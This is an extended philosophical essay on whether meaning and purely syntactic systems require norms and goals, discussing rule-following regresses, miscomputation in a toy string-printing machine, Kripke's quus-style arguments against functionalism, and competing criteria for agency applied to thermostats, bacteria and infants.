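Suppose Rosa means horse by "horse" because she follows the rule "Apply 'horse' only to horses". Following a rule takes more than acting in accordance with it, since even a vending machine does that. If Rosa follows her rule by understanding it and intending to comply, she already has a state of mind that is about horses. If all content comes from following rules, that state has its content because she follows another rule. To follow the second rule, she needs another state with content, and so on without end.

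The regress stops if Rosa can follow a rule without having any such state. But then it is hard to say how following the rule differs from merely behaving regularly. If there is no difference, the rule explains nothing, and Quine warned that it would become an "idle label".

Sellars's account of training avoids part of the problem, since a child can learn from adults before she understands any rule. But the adults' understanding still needs an explanation. Brandom holds that rules exist because people treat one another's moves as correct or incorrect. Since treating a move as correct can itself be right or wrong, he accepts that there are "norms all the way down", which critics see as a return of the regress.

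Other philosophers argue that a rule can apply to people without guiding them. Ice hockey's ban on spearing, like a traffic law, applies even to someone who knowingly breaks it. This helps explain how rules can apply to individual words and actions. But somebody had to enact the traffic law, and the players agreed to play hockey, so these examples don't show how rules could exist before anyone had thoughts with content.

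Ginsborg (2012), in *Meaning, Understanding and Normativity*, proposes a simpler kind of "ought". On her account, a speaker means something by a word if she is disposed to use it in a certain way and to regard those uses as appropriate. The speaker doesn't need to grasp a rule or know what the word means beforehand. A parrot lacks this sense of appropriateness. Alexander Miller objects that it makes no sense to regard a use as appropriate without already taking the word to have a meaning or a standard of correctness. If he is right, the regress arises again when we try to explain what it is to regard a use as appropriate.

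The dilemma is a serious problem for the claim that *following* rules creates content. It doesn't affect Whiting, who thinks that meaning gives rise to norms. It also doesn't affect teleosemanticists, because selection can give a signal a function without guiding the animal that sends it.

Attempts to explain meaning in terms of goals face much the same dilemma. A desire to refer to horses is already about horses, so it presupposes the kind of meaning it is supposed to explain. A goal that needs no representation, such as a protozoan's, avoids this problem but is hard to distinguish from a tendency towards a result.

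### Why an error matters

Two people believe that the last ferry leaves at six, but it leaves at five. One is on the quay at half past five with her luggage. The other read the timetable years ago and has no plans to travel. Their beliefs are equally false because the ferry is scheduled to leave at five. The traveller's goal explains why her mistake leaves her spending the night in a hotel. If the anti-normativists are right, goals may explain only why an error matters to someone and why she would correct it, not what makes it an error.

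Müller could reply that "error" means a kind of failure, and that only something with a goal can fail. But Wikforss's treatment of intentions weakens this reply. Someone who intends to eat an apple and eats a pear hasn't fulfilled her intention, yet it doesn't follow that she ought not to have eaten the pear. Outcomes either fulfil an intention or don't, just as uses of an expression are true or false given its meaning. If missing a goal counts as failure without any "ought", then a false signal may too. If failure does require an "ought", a goal supplies only an instrumental one, which can't be essential to meaning.

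Anti-normativism would undermine one argument that semantics requires goals, but it wouldn't prove that systems without goals can have semantics. A goal might help to determine what a symbol is about without creating any norm. On Papineau's theory, for example, a belief is true in the circumstances in which acting on it will satisfy whichever desires motivate the action.

Liebesman suggests asking what normativity is supposed to do in a theory of meaning, and then whether correctness conditions do it. This would keep the dispute from turning into a quarrel over the word "normative". Kripke used normativity to argue that no description of a speaker's dispositions could capture what she means. Anti-normativists could therefore make their case with a descriptive theory that assigns words the right correctness conditions, allows for mistakes and rules out quus. Normativists would then have to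 say what the theory left out. Most philosophers do not currently accept any such theory, and this is a better reason for caution than any intuition about the word "correct".

Boghossian thinks that such a theory might still leave out justification. Rosa's understanding of the word "green" gives her a reason to call the door "green" rather than "red", but a mere disposition to say "green" would not, since people are disposed to do many things without justification. But he warns against concluding from this that meaning is prescriptive. Seeing a green door justifies the belief that the door is green, and one can explain what it is to see a door without using the word "ought".

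## Whether purely syntactic systems already presuppose norms

Anti-normativists deny that meaning requires norms. The argument for goals faces a different difficulty if norms can exist without meaning, as Müller suspects they can. Just after saying that semantics requires norms, he adds that even a purely syntactic system seems to require them, because it rests on the notions of a well-formed formula, a rule of derivation and an axiom. He says this in one sentence and doesn't defend it. If he is right, a machine that manipulates meaningless symbols is already subject to norms and, by the premise that there are norms only where there are goals, would need goals too.

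### A system with one rule

A very small formal system is enough to test the remark. Its only symbols are a and b.

- A string is *well-formed* if it consists of one a followed by any number of b's.
- The only *axiom*, or starting string, is "ab".
- The only *rule of derivation* is that from any string one may derive the same string with "bb" added at the end.

The first few derivable strings are

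ab → abbb → abbbbb → …

"ba" is ill-formed because the a has to come first. "abb" is well-formed but not derivable. The axiom has one b and each use of the rule adds two, so every derivable string has an odd number of b's.

All of this can be stated without instructing anyone to do anything. The derivable strings are the smallest set that contains "ab" and that, whenever it contains a string x, also contains xbb. This is a definition, like the definition of a prime number. Nine is not prime and "abb" is not derivable, but neither fact is an error. Calling a string "well-formed" only classifies it, as calling something a chair does, even though the term may sound like praise. If a syntactic system is just a class of strings, Müller's three notions don't involve any norm.

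The rules do bind someone who sets out to derive strings. Suppose Mia's homework is to derive three strings in this system, and she writes "ab" and then "abb". Her teacher is right to mark this wrong. If she had been drawing a border on a birthday card, the same marks would have been fine. The "ought" is instrumental. If you want to derive strings in this system, you ought to add b's only in pairs. One could also call the rule constitutive, since someone who adds single b's isn't deriving strings in this system. On either reading, the norm applies to Mia because of what she is doing, and not to the strings themselves.

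### The Tortoise's notebook

Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) suggests that putting an "ought" into a rule would not be enough to take a person from one line to the next. The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but not yet that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to grant that if the premises are true, then the conclusion is true. The Tortoise grants this, has Achilles write it in a notebook, and asks why he should accept the conclusion now. Achilles needs another statement to cover the three already granted, then another to cover those four, and so on without the Tortoise ever reaching the conclusion.

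Achilles's mistake is to treat a rule as one more premise. In the toy system, the axiom is a string but the rule is not. A logician could add symbols to the system and write the rule out as a second axiom, but nothing further would follow from the two axioms without a rule for using them. A system with a hundred axioms and no rules has only a hundred derivable strings. Accepting a rule therefore partly involves doing something, such as writing the next line.

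Inference needs something besides premises, but the dialogue between Achilles and the Tortoise gives no reason to think that this has to be a norm. In a machine, it can simply be a cause. A normativist might reply that the Tortoise fails to see that he *ought* to accept the conclusion. But Achilles could write that in the notebook too, and the Tortoise could agree with it and still not accept the conclusion, just as he does with the "if" sentences.

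Gilbert Harman gave another reason not to read an "ought" into rules of derivation. In *Change in View* (1986), he distinguished what follows from a set of statements from what a person should come to believe. Suppose Ann believes that if her fuel gauge reads three-quarters, there is fuel in the tank, and she sees that it does. It follows that there is fuel. But if the engine has just died and a dipstick comes up dry, she should stop trusting the gauge rather than conclude that there is fuel. The rule of derivation shows only that her beliefs are inconsistent, not which of them she should give up.

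Harman also pointed out that infinitely many trivial things follow from any belief, and that it would be foolish to clutter one's mind with them. The toy system likewise has infinitely many derivable strings, but Mia has to write only three. Norms of reasoning may well exist, but the rule "add bb" isn't one of them.

### A printer with a broken tooth

It is harder to say what happens when a machine goes wrong. Suppose an engineer builds a printer for the toy system. An operator feeds in a strip of paper marked "ab", and a motor turns a wheel once. Each of the wheel's two teeth stamps a "b", so the strip comes out reading "abbb". After ten thousand strips, a tooth snaps off, and the next strip reads "abb".

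Anyone who knows the printer would call this an error. But the printer, unlike a student, has no assignment to complete, and the same physical laws govern its wheel whether it has one tooth or two. The jammed fuel gauge raised a similar difficulty, except that the strips aren't about anything. The printer may have been correctly following a different rule all along, which is to add "bb" to the first ten thousand strips and "b" to every strip after that.

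Kripke raised this problem for computers. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, reconstructs the argument from the transcript of a 1984 lecture in which Kripke, unlike in his book on Wittgenstein, was speaking for himself. His target was functionalism, which in one version treats mental states as states of a program that the brain runs. Burgess's example is *nultiplication*, a relative of quus:

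nult(x, y) = x × y, if x and y are both less than N

nult(x, y) = 0, otherwise

N is larger than any number anyone will ever give a machine, so a machine that multiplies and a machine that nultiplies will give the same answer to every problem anyone sets them.

Defining a multiplying machine as one that would always give the product if it didn't break down presupposes a program, because to break down is to stop doing what one is supposed to do, and what a machine is supposed to do depends on its program. Burgess considers this the most important point in Kripke's lecture. Unlike "rusty", which describes the machine alone, "malfunctioning" describes the machine's relation to a program. The printer with one tooth is malfunctioning if we consider it a device for adding "bb", but it is working correctly if we consider it a device for running the ten-thousand-strip rule, in which case it would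 have malfunctioned if the tooth had held.

People rarely notice this because they can usually ask the engineer. They could not if the machine had, as Kripke puts it, just fallen from the sky. Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, adds that a stuck gear or a melted component could be what some eccentric program requires. One of Feser's readers pointed out that an ordinary fuse does its job by burning out. Someone who had never heard of fuses might open a radio and think the burnt fuse was the one part that had failed.

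Burgess discusses an answer, based on David Lewis's work, that involves neither goals nor designers. On this view, some functions are more *natural* than others in themselves. Multiplication is natural and nultiplication is not, so a machine whose outputs fit both is multiplying. Burgess himself finds this hard to believe. It also seems wrong about many real devices. The reader who brought up the fuse also had a pocket calculator that showed "Error" for any result above its limit. Adding without a limit is more natural than adding up to a limit and then showing a message, but a calculator that shows the message is working as its makers intended.

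Natural selection cannot favour multiplication over nultiplication, or plus over quus. Feser extends this claim to any program, but it is less convincing for the wheel with the broken tooth. If the wheel were an organ, and animals whose organ stamped twice had left more young than those whose organ stamped once, selection would have favoured stamping twice. An organ with one tooth would then fail to perform its selected function.

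### Looking inside

Several of Feser's readers objected that nobody needs to guess a machine's program from its outputs, because they can open the machine. A technician who finds two teeth on the wheel knows that the printer will add two b's to strips not yet fed in. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that past outputs are the only evidence. But if the technician opens the printer after the accident, she will find one tooth, and she can predict just as reliably that it will add one b. The stump beside that tooth is evidence that the wheel used to have two, but whether it *should* have two depends on why somebody made it.

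Some accounts use teleofunction and similar notions to explain what a machine computes, but some philosophers think the machine's structure can explain more of this. *Kripke on functionalism and automata* defends the usual account of physical computation against Kripke and argues that the defence isn't circular. Such an account would settle what a machine computes, but showing that the machine ought to compute it would take a further step.

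Even the complete wiring may leave some of the syntax open. Consider an electronic gate with two inputs, whose output is high only when both inputs are high:

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high is 1 and low is 0 | If high is 0 and low is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| Low, high | Low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| High, low | Low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
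| High, high | High | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

The gate computes AND under the first convention and OR under the second. Measuring the voltages will not show which is right.

Searle went much further in 1990, arguing that physics does not determine syntax. He had already argued in the Chinese Room that syntax does not determine semantics. His new example was the wall behind him, which has so many moving molecules that some pattern of their movements must match the steps of a word-processing program. If such a match is enough, the wall is running the program. *Philosophy of AI* quotes his later remark that "the computation is in the eye of the beholder". Schweizer accepts this conclusion in *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time* and defends the simple mapping account, on which a system implements any computation that someone can map onto its states.

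The wall and the printer seem too different for this to be the whole truth. Someone can match the wall's molecules to the program only after the molecules have moved, and the match doesn't show what the wall would have done if a typist had pressed another key. In *How to Explain Miscomputation*, Tucker (2018) requires a computational description to cover what a system *would* do with other inputs, and to explain this by how its parts work together. The printer meets this requirement, but the wall doesn't. Tucker accepts that the requirement doesn't settle whether a gate computes AND or OR. He takes the gate's computation to be the pattern in the voltages, and writing 0 or 1 for "high" to be a convention. So Searle is right about the labels, but the voltage pattern exists whether or not anyone observes it.

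Others want a definite answer about the gate. *Teleofunction in the service of computational individuation* describes two main strategies. Mechanistic accounts like Tucker's rely on how the system is organised, and semantic accounts rely on what its states represent. The paper proposes a third, which relies on the system's function and doesn't require it to represent anything. If only the semantic strategy worked, a machine couldn't have syntax without semantics, so there could be no purely syntactic machine for Müller's remark to apply to.

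### Five ways to print "abb"

Philosophers of computation call it *miscomputation* when a machine computes something but does it wrongly. Gualtiero Piccinini holds that any theory of physical computation has to explain how this is possible. Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, lists the five kinds that Piccinini distinguishes. The printer could produce "abb" in any of these ways:

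| What the output goes against | What happened |
|---|---|
| The designer's intentions | The engineer wanted two b's but drew a wheel with one tooth |
| The blueprint | The drawing shows two teeth, but the factory cut only one |
| The machine as built | The wheel had two teeth and one snapped off |
| The intended program | A technician set the motor to half a turn |
| The intended use | The operator fed in a strip marked "a" instead of "ab" |

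The operator's strip comes out wrong although every part of the printer works. The printer adds "bb" as it should, but to a string that is neither an axiom nor derivable.

In four of the five cases, a person with an aim made the mistake. Only the snapped tooth looks like a mistake by the machine. Fresco and Primiero (2013), in *Miscomputation*, treat malfunction as just one type of miscomputation. According to Dewhurst, they separate errors of functioning from errors of design and hold that a computing system itself can make only errors of functioning. They took the distinction from Alan Turing, who remarked that abstract machines cannot make errors of functioning. This makes sense if an abstract machine, like the toy system, is only a definition, because a definition has no parts that can break.

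Dewhurst denies that even the snapped tooth leads to a miscomputation. In his example, a gate that used to compute AND becomes too sensitive and starts to compute OR. The damaged gate still responds to its inputs as its structure determines, and for Dewhurst that is all there is to computing by a rule, so the damage has changed the rule. By the same reasoning, the printer with one tooth is broken but correctly adds "b". He doesn't mind if people still use "miscomputation" loosely, but he thinks the word obscures the difference between a programmer's mistake and a worn part, which need different repairs.

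If the rule is always the one that the present structure embodies, no computer can break its rule, just as no reading could be false if it meant whatever caused it. "Correctly adds b" then means no more than "adds b". Dewhurst can accept this, because he says that a component doesn't follow a rule in the way an agent chooses to obey one. In effect, his view is that the syntax of a physical machine involves no norms, and that any norms come from the people around it.

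Tucker allows for miscomputation by distinguishing what a system computes from what it should compute. The first depends on the system's internal structure, and the second on something outside it, such as its designer's intentions, its evolutionary history or its role in a larger system. A system miscomputes when the two differ. The damaged printer computes "add b" but should compute "add bb". If its battery goes flat, it doesn't miscompute, because it isn't computing anything.

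Tucker thinks Piccinini has more trouble here, because Piccinini uses a system's proper function to determine what it is actually computing. Damage can change what a machine does without changing what it is for, so its proper function is then a poor guide to its behavior. Tucker admits that his own account has the odd consequence that solar systems may compute, although there is nothing they ought to compute. That seems acceptable, since the account accommodates both the technician, who can say what the broken printer will do next, and the engineer, who can say that it needs a new tooth.

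Tucker holds that syntactic machines are subject to norms, but that these norms come from outside the machine. According to Tucker, Piccinini defines a function as a stable contribution to a goal, which is roughly survival for an organism and the designer's or user's goal for an artefact. Müller could welcome this, but a teleosemanticist could equally say that a part of an animal's brain miscomputes when it fails to perform its selected function, whatever the animal's goals. The sources of norms for syntax are therefore the same ones that philosophers already dispute for semantics.

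### Does a theorem prover claim anything?

The same distinctions help with an online debate about whether every "is" depends on an "ought". The essay that started it argued, among other things, that people are justified in believing a mathematical theorem only if they, or others they rely on, try to interpret the notation properly and check the proof. A critic replied that a program that derives theorems from Peano's axioms for arithmetic states facts without any "ought", and would state the same facts if somebody made it part of an agent with desires.

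The essay's author replied that saying the program makes *claims* already interprets it in terms of a function, which is why one can conceive of it as broken. Another participant supported the author, arguing that a program that prints random but grammatical statements isn't a theorem prover because it doesn't follow any norms of reasoning. A second critic answered that some systems behave like Peano arithmetic under at least one interpretation and others under none, so the difference is a fact about the systems. The author accepted this but said that a mathematician still has to follow norms to be justified in believing that a particular program proves theorems of arithmetic.

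The random program supports norms less well than it seems to. A printer that stamped a random number of b's after each a would sometimes produce derivable strings, but nothing in its construction would keep the number of b's odd. We can describe this difference from the two-toothed printer without saying what either printer ought to do. The mathematician, whose position is like Mia's, is a better example. She is trying to find out whether a proof is sound, so she can do this well or badly. The author explained "ought" as a target that an agent acts to bring about, which is very close to a goal. This shows that people who check proofs have goals, but not that the proofs or the program do. If the program's output is about numbers, that may be only because people read it that way.

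### Acting in accordance with rules

Ten years after his remark about syntax, Müller repeated in *Philosophy of AI* his older view that a computer only acts in accordance with rules and doesn't follow them. He added that even acting in accordance with rules depends on an observer who interprets the computer's states suitably. He was answering critics of Searle who think a computer must find its program meaningful to respond to it.

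This seems to conflict with Müller's earlier claims. If a purely syntactic system requires norms, and a computer only manipulates syntax, then a computer should be subject to norms. Since Müller holds that norms require goals, the computer should also have goals, but he denies that such machines are trying to do anything.

Müller could reconcile the two statements by saying that the norms belong to formal systems as people use them. Mia has to follow the rule because she is doing an exercise, whereas the printer only has to be built so that it produces the strips she should produce. A computer would then be a syntactic system only because observers treat it as one, and its syntax would be derived, as a fuel gauge's meaning is. This keeps the link between norms and goals, because the goals belong to the observers. But Müller could then no longer say that a computer has syntax of its own and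 lacks only semantics, because by itself it would have neither, which is the view Searle came to hold.

### Derivable and true

Müller made his remark to show that norms are not enough for semantics. He can consistently hold that they are still necessary for it. But if syntax needs norms too, norms cannot be what separates semantics from syntax, and a lack of norms cannot explain why a system's symbols mean nothing.

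Whatever he says about norms in syntax to avoid this has a counterpart in semantics. He could give up the remark and say that the rules of a formal system only sort strings, but anti-normativists likewise say that the meaning of "green" only sorts things into green and not green. He could instead say that "abb" is a misprint only because an engineer wanted something else, but a fuel gauge that reads three-quarters when the tank is empty is also wrong only because an engineer wanted something else.

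There is still a plain difference between the two, and the toy system can show it once its strings mean something. Suppose people agree to read an a followed by n b's as a statement about the number n. Three possible agreements are:

| What the string says about n | "ab" (derivable) | "abb" (not derivable) |
|---|---|---|
| n is odd | True | False |
| n is greater than zero | True | True |
| n is even | False | True |

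The rules are the same in every row, and so are the mistakes that Mia or the printer can make in applying them. If people read the strings as saying that n is greater than zero, the damaged printer's "abb" is a misprint but a true statement. If they read them as saying that n is even, a working printer prints only false statements. The string and the rules are enough to determine whether a string is derivable, but to determine whether it is true, one also has to know what it is about. A theory that explains meaning by goals therefore has to show how a goal could make a string be about one thing rather than another, not just that a system with goals can make mistakes.

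## Where interaction ends and agency begins

Müller's dilemma for the robot FOTOC depends on a line between agents, which have goals, and things that merely interact with their surroundings. Anyone who ties meaning to goals has to say where that line runs. Philosophers have proposed several tests, and five cases show how far they agree:

- A sunflower turns to follow the sun.
- A wall-following robot keeps ten centimetres from a wall, steering away when it gets closer and towards the wall when it drifts off.
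- A thermostat controls a furnace to keep a room at about 70 degrees.
- A bacterium swims towards sugar.
- A ten-month-old infant searches for a toy that an adult has hidden.

All five are outcome-directed, but the tests differ over what else an agent needs.

### Identity, activity and norms

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets three conditions for agency. An agent must define itself as an individual distinct from its surroundings (*individuality*), be the active source of its interaction with them (*interactional asymmetry*), and regulate that interaction by its own norms (*normativity*). A kitten being warmed by its mother fails only the second condition, because it benefits from the warmth but the mother supplies it. A Parkinson's tremor fails only the third, since the movement comes from the person but doesn't serve any of her norms.

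Asymmetry is hard to pin down. A gliding bird is acting, although the wind supplies most of the energy, and someone who dives off a cliff falls in the same way as someone who slips. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore define asymmetry by what the system does to the *terms* of the interaction:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the system, E is the state of its environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations treat the system and the environment alike. The third is asymmetric because the system changes one of the conditions, p, for some period T. The diver's push, for example, changes the conditions from standing on rock to free fall, and gravity then pulls the diver down. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that the modeller often decides what counts as a condition and what counts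 as just another variable. A thermostat's switch, for example, could be modelled as either.

The individuality condition excludes the thermostat and the robot more firmly. The robot's parts stay together because somebody bolted them together, and they count as one thing with one job because people find it useful to treat them that way. If an agent's identity depended on an observer like this, the observer's identity would need another observer, and so on. An organism avoids the regress by continually rebuilding itself. It must act in certain ways to keep doing this, so it also has norms of its own. The bacterium and the infant meet all three conditions. The sunflower probably does too, but Barandiaran and colleagues require the agent as a whole to regulate its interactions, and they leave open whether reflexes qualify. The sunflower's case therefore depends on how far its turning responds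 to the state of the rest of the plant.

This approach does not limit agency to living things. In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk argues that, unlike an approach based on intentions, it can show that groups and combinations of people and machines are agents.

The account supports the argument for goals less than it seems to, because Barandiaran and colleagues use "norm" and "goal" interchangeably for simple agents. That makes it true by definition that a bacterium has norms only if it has goals, so the bacterium example can't be evidence for Müller's third premise.

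### The intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, asks how best to predict what a system does, regardless of its make-up. People can predict an alarm clock's behaviour from the physics of its parts, or more easily by assuming that it will work as designed. A third strategy, the *intentional stance*, is to treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its needs, and predict that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in detail really has beliefs.

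On Dennett's view, people ascribe beliefs and goals together. To predict where an infant will reach, we need to know both that she wants a toy and where she thinks it is. If Dennett is right, everything with content has goals, as the argument for goals concludes, but this is because we ascribe the two together and not because content depends on prior goals.

The strategy works for all five cases and many others. Dennett applies it to clams, thermostats and apple trees that are "cautious about concluding that it is spring". He even applies it to lightning, which an electrician told him can be tricked into taking a second-best path to the ground.

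Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, thinks people should talk of thoughts and wants only where doing so unifies behaviour that nothing simpler unifies. He calls this the *unity condition*. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One stimulus and one movement cover every case, so saying that it wants food adds nothing. But if a predator stalks, digs or waits depending on the situation, these activities may have nothing in common except that each is a way to get food. On Bennett's account, a predator that mistakenly chases a decoy is still seeking food, because its surroundings appear similar to ones where the chase would have succeeded.

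The infant meets Bennett's condition, but the other four don't. The bacterium's rule for swimming and tumbling is about as simple as the thermostat's. Bennett adds that only the complexity of behaviour matters, not whether the system is an animal or an artefact. A robot that reached its charger by opening doors, moving boxes or going round the back might therefore meet the condition. Barandiaran and colleagues would call the bacterium an agent but not this robot, whereas Bennett would more readily ascribe goals to the robot.

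### Reaching for the wrong box

*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) argues that the intentional stance is a poor guide to how an action begins. If we look only at the exchanges between an agent and its environment, each event traces back to an earlier one, which leads to a circle or an endless regress. Barandiaran and Rama have a weaker requirement, that a goal start shaping the action at some point, even if nothing inside the agent triggered it. For example, if you come across a 50-euro note on a walk, you weren't walking to find it, but you bend down in order to pick it up.

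They also require that the agent can adjust its behaviour as it goes, and that how the behaviour ends depends on the goal. An agent that succeeds moves on to something else, and one that fails tries a different approach or switches to another goal. The wall-following robot can adjust its course, but it would circle a free-standing pillar until its battery ran out. A thermostat wired to a broken furnace keeps signalling for heat and does nothing else.

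Barandiaran and Rama illustrate these requirements with the *A-not-B error*, which Piaget studied in infants aged eight to twelve months. An adult hides a toy at place A while the infant watches, and the infant finds it. After at least three rounds, the adult hides the toy at place B, again in full view. A few seconds later, the infant searches at A. More rounds at A make the error more likely, and it disappears at around twelve months.

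The infant's behaviour has most of the marks of pursuing a goal. Infants heading for the box changed course when experimenters moved it. When infants find nothing, they look more at the people around them, which suggests that they expected the toy. They typically repeat the error for five to seven trials before searching at B. Barandiaran and Rama found little research on what infants do immediately after a failed search, although some psychologists told them that infants occasionally go straight from A to B. This gap is significant because what happens after failure is so important to their theory.

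In their explanation of the error, repeated searches have left a motor memory that draws the infant towards A, while her short-term memory of the latest hiding draws her towards B. She doesn't have to believe that the toy is at A. Some infants look at B while crawling to A. Infants also do significantly better when they stand up for the B trials instead of sitting, which would be odd if their only problem were a false belief about the toy. Barandiaran and Rama conclude that the error lies in a lack of coordination between looking, moving and the goal of getting the toy.

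Another experiment makes it doubtful that coordination is the only standard. After infants had learned to go left to reach A, experimenters moved them to the other side of the table, so that B was now on their left. The infants went left again and found the toy, because it was at B. From their original side, the same movement would have been an error. If an adult had secretly removed the toy, an infant who both looked and reached toward B would still have found nothing. Barandiaran and Rama can say that her reach *presupposed* a toy at B, but then the toy's absence makes the reach a failure, however well coordinated it was.

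They also say that a bare habit has the goal of repeating itself. By that standard, searching at A again is a success. It is an error only if the goal of getting the toy takes priority, so to explain error, we have to specify which of an agent's goals counts.

### Where the tests disagree

In *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, Shea argues that an agent needs ways to keep its goals from undermining one another. Suppose one thermostat runs a furnace below 70 degrees and another runs an air conditioner above 65. At 67 degrees, both machines run. Each thermostat works correctly, but the house has no single target temperature. Shea points out that behaviour-based accounts like Dennett's already require some coherence, because observers identify goals from consistent patterns of behaviour. Accounts based on real internal representations have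 to add this as a separate requirement.

A single thermostat never has to weigh one goal against another. A bacterium that approaches food and avoids poison may have to when both are in the same place. The infant has more to balance, since she may want to please the adult as well as get the toy.

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, draws no single line between agents and other things. Dung gives each system a profile with five dimensions:

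- *goal-directedness*, which in its minimal form means seeking or maintaining some state in many different situations;
- *autonomy*, or acting without someone's prompting;
- *efficacy*, or affecting the world without someone's help;
- *planning*, which requires having learned that one thing is useful for getting another;
- *intentionality*, or acting for reasons that one can reflect on.

Dung says that a pocket calculator has no goals because it doesn't keep seeking or maintaining any state. By the same reasoning, the thermostat has a minimal goal. It also switches the furnace on without prompting and warms the room without help, so its profile matches the bacterium's at the minimal level.

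The table applies all the tests to the five cases. The philosophers who proposed the tests discuss only some of these cases, so several verdicts are extrapolations.

| Case | Three conditions for agency | Starts, adjusts and ends for a goal | Dung's dimensions minimally met | May have to weigh goals | Intentional stance | Bennett's unity condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunflower | Probably | No | 3 of 5 | No | Yes | No |
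| Wall-following robot | No | No | 3 of 5 | No | Yes | No |
| Thermostat | No | No | 3 of 5 | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Doubtful | 3 of 5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Infant | Yes | Yes | 4 of 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Test results differ most for the bacterium, which does well on tests of whose norms a system acts on but badly on tests of how varied its behaviour is. Müller needs a system to pass both kinds of test. The standard must belong to the system, or the system is like a fuel gauge, whose standard is not its own. The system's behaviour must also be varied enough to show what the standard is, or we cannot tell what would count as a failure.

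### The circularity objection

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes goals that work much like sentences. The goal of running the Boston Marathon can combine with the goal of avoiding injury to form a new goal. A goal can also combine with knowledge, so a runner who learns that stretching prevents injuries starts to stretch.

Abel and Ho separate a goal's form from its content. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from numerical rewards, a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. In their view, rewards get their content from the preferences among ways of behaving that they stand for. In 2021, Abel and other researchers proved that rewards in their usual form can't express some preferences. Suppose a rat turns left or right in each of two rooms, and its trainer wants it to make the same turn both times. Rewards that depend only on the current room and turn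 can't express this, because the reward for turning left in the second room would have to be higher than the reward for turning right if the rat had gone left in the first room, and lower if it had gone right.

If all goals have content in this way, explaining semantics by goals is circular.

This objection doesn't refute the claim that semantics requires goals. Goals and content might arise together, as they do on Dennett's view, just as buyers and sellers require each other and neither comes first. But Müller uses the lack of goals to explain why a robot's symbols can't succeed or fail in referring. For that explanation to be fundamental, he needs goals that don't already refer to anything. Abel and Ho allow for such goals, since they don't say that every goal must be able to combine with others in this way.

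### Goals that are not representations

Barandiaran and Rama think a goal can guide behaviour without the agent encoding it. They compare it to the shape of a landscape, which guides a rolling ball without pushing it. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, likewise distinguish being goal-directed from *having a goal*. One of their examples is blood clotting. Platelets have no receptors for injury, but they respond to a short sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein they reliably meet when a blood vessel is damaged. Clotting can still go wrong by starting when it shouldn't, failing to start, or stopping too late.

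This avoids the circle, but a goal in this sense is hard to distinguish from a function, like the heart's function of pumping blood. If clotting is enough for a goal, the claim that norms require goals is easy to accept. But then Müller's view differs little from views that derive norms from biological functions.

A tendency to return to some state is weaker still. *A Matter of Time* (2026) warns that the concept of agency loses its use if it applies wherever an observer can pick out a preferred state. Even a ball in a bowl has such a state, since it rolls back to the bottom after every nudge. Barandiaran and Rama add that if a goal were simply the state in which a system ends up, nothing could ever fail, and the main goal of every living thing would be to die. They also note that a goal normally loses its pull once it is reached. An infant who has found the toy stops searching and starts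 to play, but the bottom of the bowl still attracts the ball after the ball gets there.

Set points do better than the bowl because they allow for failure. If the furnace breaks, the thermostat is still set to 70 while the room cools to 50, so the room misses a standard that doesn't depend on its actual temperature. But the owner chose that standard, and missing it makes no difference to the thermostat. A bacterium's need to stay alive doesn't depend on an owner, so self-maintenance is a better source of success and failure that belong to the system. But self-maintenance is too general a standard to determine whether a particular state of the bacterium is about sugar, food or nothing.

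Even a precise set point leaves open what the goal is. If someone holds a candle under a thermostat in a cold room, it turns the furnace off. It may have reached the goal of a warm sensor or missed the goal of a warm room, and nothing else it does determines which. *Desire homuncularism*, a talk on Dennett's late work, describes such goals as referentially "thin". It compares a company that pursues only profit with a volunteer club. False numbers in a spreadsheet might satisfy the company's goal, but the club's goals come from its members' different wishes, so fooling the club would require fooling each member. According to the talk, Dennett came to think that a real mind has to consist of parts that themselves care about something in a simpler way. A goal may not require that much, but the comparison suggests why a system's goal is clearer when the system has several independent ways to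 check an outcome.

Goals that are not representations can therefore help Müller explain success and failure in action, but not yet truth and falsity. The infant who searches at A fails to get the toy whether or not she represents it as being there.

### Telling a goal from a tendency

Blocking a system's usual way to an outcome, so that only a different kind of movement will achieve it, reveals more about whether the system has a goal than nudging it does. Recovering from a nudge doesn't show that a system has a goal, since the ball in the bowl recovers too. The thermostat can't light a stove when the furnace breaks, but infants who come to a steep slope or a cliff can find another way to get where they are going.

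Another intervention, which psychologists call *reward devaluation*, changes the value of the outcome. In Abel and Ho's example, a rat has learned to run to water in a maze, and the experimenter then moves the water. If the rat stops running to the old place after very little retraining, researchers take this as evidence of a goal. If it keeps going there, it was probably acting from habit. On Dung's account, an animal under habitual control has learned which actions are valuable in which situations. Under goal-directed control, it represents the value of the outcome separately from the ways of getting it, so a change in either can alter its behaviour straight away.

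A system can also combine goals. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that picks up a small blue cheese on its way to a big one, and in another situation picks up a small pink cheese instead. When all three are present, averaging the two routes might send the rat straight to the big cheese, past both small ones. A rat that combined its goals instead would plan a new route and collect all three.

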